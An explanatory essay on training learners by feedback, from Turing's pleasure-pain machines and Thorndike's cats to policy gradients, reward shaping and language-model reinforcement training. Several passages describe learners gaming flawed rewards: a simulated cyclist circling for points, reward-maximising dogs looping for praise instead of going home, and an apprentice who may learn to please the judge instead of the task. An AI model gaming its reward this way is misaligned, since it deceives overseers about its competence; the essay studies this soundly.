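# Training a general learner by a teacher's judgements: how feedback shapes what it becomes good at

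## What it means to train a general learner by a teacher's judgements

A learner can acquire skill from a teacher's judgements. The learner does something, the teacher evaluates it, and the evaluation changes what the learner tends to do next. Animal trainers have worked this way for thousands of years. In computing, the method is called reinforcement learning, and the Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2024 Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for laying its foundations. The award announcement defined reinforcement learning as learning to behave more successfully with the help of a reward signal (ACM, 2025).

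A general learner is a system whose training method does not depend on any one task, so feedback can in principle teach it many. ACM lists several uses of reinforcement learning, including the board game Go, a robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube, chip design, internet advertising and chatbots. These tasks have little in common, but engineers applied the same principle of learning from reward to each and changed what earned the reward.

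### The training loop

An apprentice cook makes sauces under a head chef who says little. The apprentice tastes a sauce, finds it flat and adds lemon. The chef tries a spoonful and either nods or pushes the pan back. That response makes the apprentice slightly more or less likely to add lemon when a sauce tastes flat. The loop of acting, judging and changing repeats with the next pan.

The apprentice's rule for choosing what to do is called the policy. A policy gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, usually written π(a | s). When a sauce tastes flat, the apprentice might add salt with probability 0.50, add lemon with probability 0.30, and do nothing with probability 0.20. After a week of nods for lemon, those figures might be 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. According to ACM, Barto and Sutton built their theory on a mathematical model in which a learner acts in a partly random environment,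 receives a reward after each step, and tries to collect the largest total reward over the long run. Their learner doesn't need to know beforehand how the environment works or what earns a reward, which is largely why the method fits so many tasks.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper on whether machines can think, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) defined a reward as a signal that makes the behaviour before it more likely, and a punishment as a signal that makes it less likely. He added that these definitions don't presuppose any feelings in the machine. ACM defines reward as a signal related to the quality of the behaviour. A signal can fit one definition but not the other. If a teacher nods at an apprentice's poor sauce, the nod makes poor sauces more likely, while a fair verdict that never reaches the apprentice changes nothing. It therefore helps to separate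 the judgement, which is the teacher's evaluation, from the reward, which is a signal that acts on the learner.

A domain is a family of tasks that draw on the same knowledge and that the teacher judges in the same way. Sauces and pastry are separate domains, so a year of a chef's nods over sauces may not improve an apprentice's pastry. Competence is how reliably the learner does what the task really requires, such as making sauces that diners enjoy. The chef's nods are only a measure of competence. If the chef can hardly taste salt, the chef will approve oversalted sauces, and the apprentice will earn more nods while making sauces that diners enjoy less.

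A learned interest is something the learner tends to produce or pursue even when it isn't needed to earn reward. For example, an apprentice cook whose chef always approved of buttery sauces may put butter in everything at home, where the chef isn't judging. The term describes only behaviour, and leaves open whether the apprentice has come to love butter or whether a machine has any feeling behind what it does.

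The phrase "negative reinforcement" regularly causes confusion in this field. To a psychologist, "reinforcement" is whatever makes a behaviour more frequent, and "negative" means that something unpleasant goes away. If the chef shouts until the worktop is clean, and the apprentice cleans up sooner the next day, the end of the shouting has negatively reinforced cleaning. In everyday speech, and in much writing about machines, the phrase means punishment, such as shouting at the apprentice for burning a sauce. The statistician I. J. Good used it without defining it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a monograph he finished in 1964. He expected that a machine able to surpass every human intellect would learn partly by "positive and negative reinforcement", much as a child does. He almost certainly meant reward and punishment, since under the psychologist's definition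 the machine's instructor would have no way to discourage anything.

### Turing's machine with pleasure and pain inputs

Turing had tried out the idea two years before the 1950 paper. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains in *Child machines* that he was interested in what he called unorganised machines, which have a largely random construction. He supposed that an infant's cortex is one of them and that suitable training would organise it. One version, the P-type of 1948, was a computer with an incomplete program and two special inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain.

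The machine filled the gaps in its program with tentative instructions. A pain signal cancelled them and a pleasure signal made them permanent, so the program gradually became complete. In the terms used above, the P-type began with a policy that was partly guesswork. Turing meant the teacher to give pain when the behaviour was wrong and pleasure when it was "particularly right". The machine also had other inputs, the "sense stimuli", which carried neither pleasure nor pain.

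Turing was disappointed with the results. The programmable computers available to him in the 1940s were people who carried out a set of rules by hand with pencil, paper and rubber. Proudfoot reports that one of his methods was to let the machine run under continuous pain, and that it then learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He thought that he could probably organise a P-type into a universal machine, one able to carry out any computation, but that this would not be easy without giving it a systematic external memory. By 1950 he judged that he had taught such a machine a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" to count as a real success.

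Two suggestions from this early work have lasted better than the experiment did. First, Turing proposed to automate the teacher by programming definite "teaching policies" into the computer. He would then leave the whole system running and come back later, like a school inspector, to check its progress. Second, Turing thought that later in its education the machine would treat certain conditions as desirable or undesirable because they had so often accompanied pleasure or pain. An angry look from the schoolmaster would then have the same effect as the cane. At that stage the learner is responding to a sign of punishment without being punished, which comes close to a learned interest.

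### The child machine and the limits of reward

In 1950, Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, because writing an adult mind directly would take too long. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would need a program of up to a thousand million binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

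The teacher judges what the child machine does, while the experimenter judges the machine itself and tries another design if one learns badly. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement taking the place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a change likely to fix it.

But Turing did not think that reward and punishment were enough to educate the pupil, because they convey too little information. If the teacher can send only two kinds of signal, each signal answers at most one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information, and N signals can distinguish at most 2^N possibilities. Twenty answers can pick one item out of about a million, but learning a long text takes many more. Turing wrote that a pupil would end up "very sore indeed" if he could discover the text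 of "Casabianca", a forty-line poem that generations of British schoolchildren had to recite, only by asking questions and receiving a blow for every "no".

Rough arithmetic shows how many blows the pupil would take to learn the poem this way. Suppose the pupil already knows that the poem uses only about a thousand common words. Identifying one word then takes about ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, since 2^10 is 1,024. The poem has more than two hundred words, so the pupil needs over two thousand questions, and about half of the answers will be blows. A teacher could read the poem aloud in a couple of minutes. A finer scale of marks would not solve the problem, because a mark on a hundred-point scale carries at most log2 100, or about 6.6 bits.

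The limit applies to what the pupil learns from the teacher's signals, and a pupil may learn much from other sources. Turing counted experience outside education as one of the things that make an adult mind. He also wanted a second, "unemotional" channel for teaching. Rewards and punishments would train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and the orders would then carry most of the content.

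He sketched how a machine with a built-in system of logic might obey orders. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher has said so. It also holds as established that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the order itself as an established fact, and it is built to carry out any established order. It therefore starts the homework without the teacher giving a reward.

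### How developers make a language model

According to ACM, researchers made little progress on learning from reward in the decades after Turing, apart from Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the late 1950s, which learned by playing against itself. Barto and Sutton revived the subject around 1980. The large practical successes came in the past fifteen years, after researchers combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. One of them is the chatbot ChatGPT, whose training shows how Turing's plan has developed.

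ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The network consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, which start out random, so its output is gibberish at first. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each point, the training program looks up the token that actually comes next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. These adjustments reduce −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true token.

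Nobody judges the network's output during pretraining, because the text supplies the right answer at every step. The text also provides much more information than a yes-or-no judgement. A token that the network gave a one-in-eight chance carries three bits, and a page holds hundreds of tokens. The pretrained network can continue almost any text in the same style, but that does not yet make it useful. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, since both kinds of page exist.

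In the next stage, imitation, developers collect requests paired with good answers, some written by people and some by other models. They train the network to predict these answers using the same procedure as before. After comparatively few examples, the network responds to questions by answering them.

The loop of acting and judging begins only then. The situation is the user's request together with what the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the network assigns to possible next tokens. The model writes several answers to a request, something scores them, and the training program raises the probability of the answers that did well and lowers that of the others. The source of the score depends on the task. People may compare answers and say which they prefer, but they cannot read the millions of answers that training produces,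 so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. In mathematics a program can compare the result with a known answer, and in programming it can run the code against tests. Another AI model may also score the answers. These automatic graders are a more developed version of the teaching policies that Turing wanted to leave running.

ACM describes two phases in the making of ChatGPT, the second being reinforcement learning from human feedback. More detailed accounts place imitation between them, and developers vary, mix and repeat the stages. Reinforcement has become a larger share of training with the so-called reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* credits reinforcement learning with making these models possible. The order of the later stages resembles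 the one in Good (1962), which compared training a brain-like machine to training a baby. There, demonstration combined with reinforcement came first, followed by talk combined with reinforcement.

The main difference from Turing's proposal is pretraining. A network with random weights does resemble his notebook of blank sheets, but by the time the teacher makes the first judgement, the network has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This changes what a single bit of feedback can do. A pretrained model may well be able to recite "Casabianca" already, so the teacher doesn't have to spell out the poem through reward and punishment. The teacher needs only enough judgements to make the model recite it when a user asks, instead of writing an essay about Victorian verse. Turing's machine would learn through reward to follow instructions in a language, whereas a language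 model can make sense of instructions before it receives any reward. But when such a model does something well after training, it is hard to tell whether the rewards created the skill or only made the model use one it already had.

Turing's guesses about what such a learner would become good at were mixed. He hoped for a snowball effect, in which everything the machine had learnt would make the next thing easier. According to Proudfoot, he also expected a machine without a body to do well at cryptography but have trouble with languages, which seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and movement. Language models have no limbs and, in their basic form, no senses, yet languages were among the first things they mastered. How human or abstract a task looks is evidently a poor guide to whether training will make a machine good at it.

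Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He thought that very many forms would do, which he saw as convenient because a partly random search would soon find one. But it also means that the teacher's approval doesn't show what the learner has come to pursue. An apprentice who has learned to make good sauces and one who has learned to read the chef's face may win exactly the same approval, and the difference shows only when somebody else tastes the sauces. The chef can't look inside the apprentice's head to find out which skill was learned, and Turing observed that a machine's teacher will often know very little about what is going on inside it.

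## What one reward or punishment changes in the learner

### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

In *Animal Intelligence*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) described shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes, putting food outside and timing their escapes. Each box's door opened when the cat did one particular thing, such as clawing a loop, pressing a lever or turning a button. At first a cat clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach until it opened the door by accident. One cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15. In the last four of its 24 trials it took between 6 and 8 seconds.

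Thorndike concluded that the pleasure of escaping gradually "stamped in" the successful movement while the useless ones died out. The movement didn't need any sensible connection with the door. One box had no mechanism for the cat to work, and Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself. Cats soon began to lick themselves as soon as they were inside. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with a movement or two of the tongue, which he could not explain.

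Thorndike summed up such results in the law of effect. When satisfaction closely follows a response to a situation, the response becomes more firmly connected with that situation and is more likely to recur in it. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. By satisfaction he meant a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. This definition makes the law testable, because an observer can check separately what an animal tries to keep and what it repeats. Turing later defined reward by its effect on behaviour, which would make the law true by definition.

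Repetition seems to matter mainly because it gives feedback something to act on. Thorndike believed at first that repetition alone strengthens a response, but *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) recounts that he largely gave this up around 1930. He asked blindfolded volunteers to draw hundreds of four-inch lines. Without feedback, the lengths they drew most often at the start did not become more common. When he told them the actual length after each attempt, they improved.

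Hearst also stresses that in this theory the reward is not part of what the animal learns. The cat only becomes more inclined to claw the loop when in that box, and does not come to expect food. The simplest learning rule for machines works the same way.

### The policy-gradient rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of learning rules for neural networks under the name REINFORCE. After the learner has taken an action a in a situation s and received a reward, the rule changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its policy:

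change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(a | s)

The gradient has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the log-probability of the action taken changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters along the gradient therefore makes the action more likely in that situation, and moving them the opposite way makes it less likely.

The logarithm corrects for how often the learner tries each action. A common action comes up more often, so without a correction it would collect more adjustments than a rare action of equal merit. The gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π, so a rare action gets a larger push each time it occurs. On average the two effects cancel:

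Σ π(a) × reward(a) × [gradient of π(a) / π(a)] = Σ reward(a) × gradient of π(a)

The right-hand side is the gradient of the expected reward. A single update may lower the expected reward, but the average update is in the direction that raises it fastest.

The baseline is the reward that counts as neutral, usually the learner's recent average. A mark of 6 out of 10 works as a reward for an apprentice who usually gets 4 and as a punishment for one who usually gets 8. If a teacher gives everything the same mark, the difference from the average is zero and the learner stops changing. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh derive the rule with the baseline included. Subtracting the baseline makes single updates less erratic. It doesn't change their average direction, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so any changes in them must sum to 0.

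The step size sets how much one judgement changes the learner. If it is too small, the learner needs an enormous number of judgements, and if it is too large, a lucky guess can fix the learner's behaviour too early.

Suppose a learner has to choose between three answers, A, B and C. It has one parameter for each answer, a score, and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. All three scores start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 1/3. The entry in the gradient is 1 − p for the answer the learner chose and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability of the answer that entry belongs to. The step size is 1 and the baseline is 0.

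The learner chooses A and the teacher gives +1. The score of A rises by 1 − 1/3, or 2/3, and the scores of B and C each fall by 1/3. Since e^(2/3) is about 1.95 and e^(−1/3) is about 0.72, the new probabilities are roughly 0.58 for A and 0.21 each for B and C.

If the teacher gives −1 instead, A's score falls by 2/3 and the scores of B and C each rise by 1/3. The probabilities become about 0.16 for A and 0.42 each for B and C.

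### What a punishment leaves open

The reward leaves the learner with one clear favourite, but the punishment only steers it away from A. B and C gain equally, although one of them may be as wrong as A.

When exactly one answer is correct, the difference in information between hearing "right" and hearing "wrong" grows with the number of options. With a thousand equally likely answers, "right" gives the learner log2 1000, or about 10 bits. "Wrong" rules out one answer and gives log2 (1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits.

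Thorndike came to a similar view by experiment. Hearst describes one experiment in which young chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a minute of food and company in a large compartment, and each of the others led to 30 seconds of confinement. Reward reliably strengthened a choice, while punishment had little or no effect. Thorndike got the same result when he called people's responses to long lists of words "right" or "wrong", and he withdrew the half of his law of effect that said discomfort weakens a response.

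These experiments probably understate the effect of punishment. The punishment, half a minute in a small space, was mild compared with the reward, a minute of food and company. Chicks often refused to enter any alley on the trial after a punishment, and Thorndike did not count those trials. Hearst also points out that "wrong" carries less information than "right". The psychologist B. F. Skinner at first agreed that punishment weakens behaviour only temporarily, but later accepted that severe punishment can work well.

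The learner in the worked example had no initial preference between B and C. A pretrained language model has strong tendencies before the first judgement, so making one answer less likely may make a good one more likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the extent of this effect in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. (Their title uses "negative reinforcement" in its everyday sense of punishment.) They trained two models from the Qwen family on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH collection. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked each answer +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. One copy of each model learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on both kinds with two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

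They then counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. This measures reliability when k is 1, but when k is 256 it measures whether the model can still find the answer at all, which depends on how varied its attempts are. The table gives the percentage of problems that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on the MATH test set and on the 2025 papers of the American competition AIME.

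| Further training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training with punishment alone produced almost all of the single-attempt gain on MATH, and the model did no worse at 256 attempts. Training with reward alone also made the model more reliable, but it then failed on problems it could previously solve with enough tries. The AIME results are weaker evidence because the 2025 papers have only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 per cent is two problems.

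The other model, Qwen3-4B, has an ordinary mode and a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long working. Zhu and colleagues trained the ordinary mode. When they only punished wrong answers, it reached 94.0 per cent on a single attempt at MATH, close to the thinking mode's 94.5 per cent. Only rewarding right answers did not improve it. Evidently the model already had most of the skill, and punishment removed habits that kept the model from using it.

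This can happen when the answers start with unequal probabilities. Suppose A, B and C start at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the teacher gives A −1 under the same rule as before. The new probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. B gains 0.14 and C only 0.02, because each unchosen answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability. If pretraining has made B the best alternative, punishing A is a fairly good way to teach B. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives a general proof that when a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of what one of them loses goes to the others.

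Zhu and colleagues think this protects what the model learned in pretraining. If a wrong answer contains a token the model was nearly certain of, such as a routine piece of grammar, that token's probability hardly changes, because the factor 1 − p is close to zero. Training on wrong answers also stops by itself once the model no longer produces them.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mechanism as a danger. It argues that punishment makes likely options likelier and rare but valid ones rarer, until the model's attempts are all alike. The two accounts can both be right, because punishing the most likely answer spreads the probability out, while punishing an unlikely one concentrates it further. If the teacher punishes C in the example instead of A, the probabilities become about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. A's probability rises, and B's falls even though nobody has judged it.

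Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in training in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Increasing the penalty on probable tokens in wrong answers kept the model's choices more varied, while increasing it on improbable tokens made them less varied. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A near miss is a mistake the model might really make, so ruling it out changes more of its behaviour.

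Tang and colleagues also repeated the training on wrong answers alone with three models, and the result held only in part. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved again, though less than with both right and wrong answers. A model that had already learned to reason by imitation got worse. The third, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. The researchers' explanation is that the training keeps moving probability away from likely tokens and eventually onto irrelevant ones. Reward alone also did harm, since the same model began to guess answers without working them out.

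Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, and they tested only Qwen models. They got better results by also training on right answers at a tenth of their normal weight. The model then solved 76.6 per cent of MATH problems with one attempt and 96.7 per cent with 256. Tang and colleagues got their best results when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. A learner that already has good alternatives to its wrong answers can improve for a time mainly through punishment, but it needs some reward to keep those alternatives likely.

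### Rewards that come late

These experiments gave every token in an answer the same mark. One arithmetic error therefore lowers the probability of all the correct steps around it, in an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Because correct steps also appear in correct answers, the unfair marks tend to cancel out, but only after a lot of training.

Animals also have trouble learning from delayed feedback. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the one-second box and almost certainly never to learn in the five-hundred-second box. He wrote that an electric shock has little or no effect on an act that took place ten or twenty seconds earlier.

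Temporal-difference learning, a method that Barto and Sutton developed, deals with delay by having the learner predict its rewards. The value of a state, written V(state), is the total reward that the learner expects from that point on. After each step the learner compares its old prediction with what it now knows:

temporal-difference error = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward received on that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things turned out better than predicted. The learner adds the step size times the error to V(state). It can also replace (reward − baseline) with the error in the policy-gradient rule, so that an action earns credit as soon as it improves the learner's prospects.

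For example, an apprentice cook roasts bones, turns them into stock and finishes the sauce, and then the chef nods. The nod is a reward of 1, the other steps bring no reward, and γ and the step size are 1. All three predictions start at 0.

| Attempt | Error on leaving "bones roasted" | Error on leaving "stock made" | Error on leaving "sauce finished" | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
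| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

On the second attempt, making the stock leads to the finished sauce, which now has a value of 1, so the error for that step is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The nod no longer produces an error, because the cook expected it. The error moves back one step with each attempt, and states that precede the reward gain value of their own, as the schoolmaster's angry look did in Turing's sketch. If the chef withholds the nod on a fifth attempt, the error at the last step is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

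Unlike Thorndike's cat, this learner comes to expect something. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the temporal-difference error with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release the signalling chemical dopamine, and found a similar pattern. An unexpected drop of fruit juice made these cells fire in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired in a burst after the signal and no longer responded to the juice. When the expected juice didn't arrive, the cells fired less than usual just when it was due.

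The direction and timing of these changes fit the theory very well. The burst stays with the signal after learning because the signal comes without warning. The firing tracks the size of the error less closely. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their activity can rise much further than it can fall, and a drop measures disappointment less precisely than a burst measures a pleasant surprise. Some of the cells also respond to new or striking events that no reward follows. These recordings can show that the firing resembles a prediction error, but other experiments are needed to establish that it causes learning.

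### Shaping and the cyclist who rode in circles

Prediction can carry a reward back to earlier steps only if the learner gets the reward at least once, and the teacher has nothing to reward if the learner never solves the task by chance. In one of Thorndike's boxes, four of the five cats never learned to escape.

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner explained how to use shaping to teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its cage. The trainer first gives food when the bird turns slightly towards the spot. Once the bird does this often, the trainer rewards it only for moving towards the spot, then for coming closer, then for pushing its head forward, and finally for touching the spot with its beak. Each reward makes a new set of movements common, and the trainer picks the next step from these. Skinner noted that without shaping, the complete act might have a probability of zero.

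Training a behaviour one stage at a time can save a lot of time. As a rough example, suppose a behaviour has five stages and an untrained animal gets each one right in one attempt out of ten. It performs the whole sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. If the trainer rewards each stage separately, and each becomes reliable before the next begins, the animal needs only about ten attempts to earn the first reward at each stage.

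Skinner's trainer stops paying for the early stages once the bird has mastered them. A program that pays for progress throughout training can go badly wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for moving towards the goal and did not punish it for moving away. The cyclist rode in circles near the starting point. (The bicycle later became well known in the field, and Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, based the cover of their textbook on its paths.)

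Suppose the cyclist earns one point for every metre it moves towards a goal a kilometre away, and loses none for riding away. A straight ride earns 1,000 points. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns about 60 points, because the cyclist moves about 60 metres towards the goal before turning back. After 17 laps, it has earned more than it would by riding straight to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's reward therefore made circling a good policy, even though it was useless for the task they intended.

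The obvious repair is to charge as much for a metre lost as the teacher pays for a metre gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The teacher gives every state a number Φ(state), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. On each step the learner receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus:

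bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

The theorem states that a policy which is best with the bonus is also best without it. The reason becomes clear when the bonuses along a path through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on are added up. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γ^t times as much, so the total is:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The term γΦ(s1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s2). Every potential in the middle of the path cancels in this way. After T steps, only two terms remain:

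γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)

If the path ends in a final state with a potential of zero, the first of these terms is zero. On an endless path it shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the learner started. A policy that would have earned G in total now earns G − Φ(s0). The change is the same for every policy from that starting point, so their ranking stays the same. With γ at 1, the cyclist gains 60 points on the way in and loses 60 on the way out of each lap.

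Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form makes the wrong policy best in some task. A teacher who knows the task well may still be able to use such a bonus safely, but has no general guarantee.

The guarantee has practical limits. If the teacher stops every attempt after a fixed time, the term γ^T Φ(sT) does not vanish, and the learner earns some reward for merely finishing near the goal. The theorem also assumes that the potentials stay the same throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that current systems often change the guidance as the learner improves, and that researchers have not settled how fast it can change before learning becomes unstable. Finally, the theorem concerns only which policy is best, and a poor choice of potential can make that policy very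 slow to find.

The most helpful potential is the true value of each state, meaning the total reward that the best policy would earn from there. The reward plus the bonus then equals the temporal-difference error for that policy. On average, this sum is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the learner can choose well by looking one step ahead. But a teacher who knew these values would already know how to do the task, so in practice teachers use rough guesses, such as the distance to the goal.

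## How a teacher's judgements become a training signal

Williams's rule and the temporal-difference error both treat a reward as a number. When a person supplies that number, its meaning isn't obvious. Someone who presses a button marked "good" may be approving the last step, pointing towards the next one or encouraging the learner. Developers have to choose one interpretation before the learner can use the press, and a learner built on the wrong one can follow its teacher's feedback exactly and still never finish the task.

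### How people teach a learner they can watch

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The teachers could send a score between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging a mouse up or down, but they could not give orders or move anything themselves. If they clicked on an object first, the score applied to that object. Each person earned between five and ten dollars, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could make alone afterwards.

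Sophie ran on Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps a value for every action in every situation. The program treated each score as a reward for what Sophie had just done, even when the teacher had attached it to an object. But many teachers apparently used some scores to tell Sophie what to pick up next. The clearest sign is that 15 of the 18 teachers scored an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, and more than half did so often. No correct sequence of steps includes putting an empty bowl back, so they can't have been scoring something Sophie had already done.

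In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) use "guidance" for advice about future actions and "feedback" for judgements of past ones. A program that confuses the two can reinforce the wrong action. If the teacher praises the bowl to direct Sophie to it, but Sophie has just put down the spoon, the program makes putting down the spoon more likely.

Most of the teachers also praised more than they blamed, even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that people may treat the robot as a social creature that needs encouragement, and a few participants said they expected praise to work better. Blame may also have seemed useless, because a Q-learner shows the effect of a punishment only when it returns to the same situation, which can take a long time. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

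The teachers changed their methods as they watched. The number of scores they gave per action rose through the first three quarters of training and averaged 0.77 over the whole session. Thomaz and Breazeal had expected feedback to decline over time, as it had in an earlier study. In interviews, many teachers said they had given more feedback once they saw that it helped. Teachers also tried attaching scores to objects, and many stopped when this made no visible difference.

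Thomaz and Breazeal then gave teachers a separate way to guide Sophie. Clicking on an object limited Sophie's next action to one involving that object, and did not change the record of past rewards. They also made Sophie look for one second at each object it was considering before it acted. A long hesitation showed the teacher that Sophie was uncertain and gave them time to help.

### Praise as an incentive and praise as a message

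*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examined what people expect a learner to do with praise. A teacher may intend praise as an incentive, which the learner wants and will act to get more of, or as a message that the step was correct. Both lead to the same behaviour for a single choice, such as which lever to press, but to different behaviour when a task takes several steps.

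A learner that takes feedback as an incentive gives each action a value:

Q(s, a) = f + γ × (the most feedback it can expect to collect from then on)

Here f is the feedback for the action itself, and γ again makes later feedback count for less. A learner that takes feedback as a message tries to work out which policy the teacher has in mind. It uses Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

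P(target policy | feedback) ∝ P(target policy) × P(f1 | target policy) × P(f2 | target policy) × …

Each factor is the probability that a teacher with that target would have given that piece of feedback. The learner then chooses the action most likely to belong to the target.

Ho and colleagues used a task in which people teach a cartoon dog to walk home. The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and the house is at the top right. The correct path goes up two tiles and then right two, and the other four tiles are garden. Suppose the owner gives +1 for every correct step, including a step from the garden onto the path, and −1 for every wrong one. A dog standing next to the house can go in, which earns +1 and ends the day. It can also step down into the garden (−1), left onto the path (+1), up (+1) and right (+1), which returns it to the same tile with a net reward of 2.

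With γ at 0.9, walking this loop forever is worth about 4.2 points to the dog and going in is worth 1, so a dog that maximises reward never goes home. This holds unless γ is below about 0.74. A dog that treats the same scores as messages learns the route easily, because every score correctly marks a step as right or wrong.

Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had named the problem "positive circuits" and traced it to people's tendency to give more praise than blame. The same fault kept the simulated cyclist riding in circles, but here it comes from ordinary teachers' feedback rather than a faulty program.

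In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 dogs that each made one move. The scale ran from a mild electric shock at −1, through scolding, nothing and praise, to treats at +1. The feedback of 36 people contained at least one loop that would have given the dog a positive total. Feedback for the longest loop, of six steps, totalled +1.20 on average. When asked what a dog would like, 35 of the 39 thought it would rather be scolded twice and praised four times than get nothing at all. Most of them had therefore created loops that they thought a dog would enjoy.

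About two-fifths of the teachers rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another two-fifths rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Ho's earlier analysis of these data, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, found only one person whose scores resembled an incentive scheme. Experience with dogs didn't seem to help. In a later experiment, the 12 dog owners gave the six-step loop an average of 1.16 and the other 25 people gave it 0.44, although a repeat did not clearly confirm the difference.

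A sensible teacher might praise every step at first and stop once the dog knows the way. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog programmed to improve and then walk home perfectly for seven days. Praise for the steps before the last one fell from nearly 0.9 at the start to about 0.43 on the twelfth day. By then the six-step loop was worth only 0.19 on average, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The teachers did cut back their praise, but slowly, and this dog never took advantage of the praise.

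In the last set of experiments, the dogs actually learned. One group of 180 people taught six kinds of learner, four that maximised reward and two that treated feedback as a message. All six learned to stay on the path, but people could teach the whole task only to the two that treated feedback as a message. The reward-maximising learners collected praise on the path and did not enter the house, and their teachers did not reduce their praise for the early steps. Simulated teachers that saved their reward for entering the house taught the task to every kind of learner. The difference between the two types of learner also appeared when the learners looked like preschool children.

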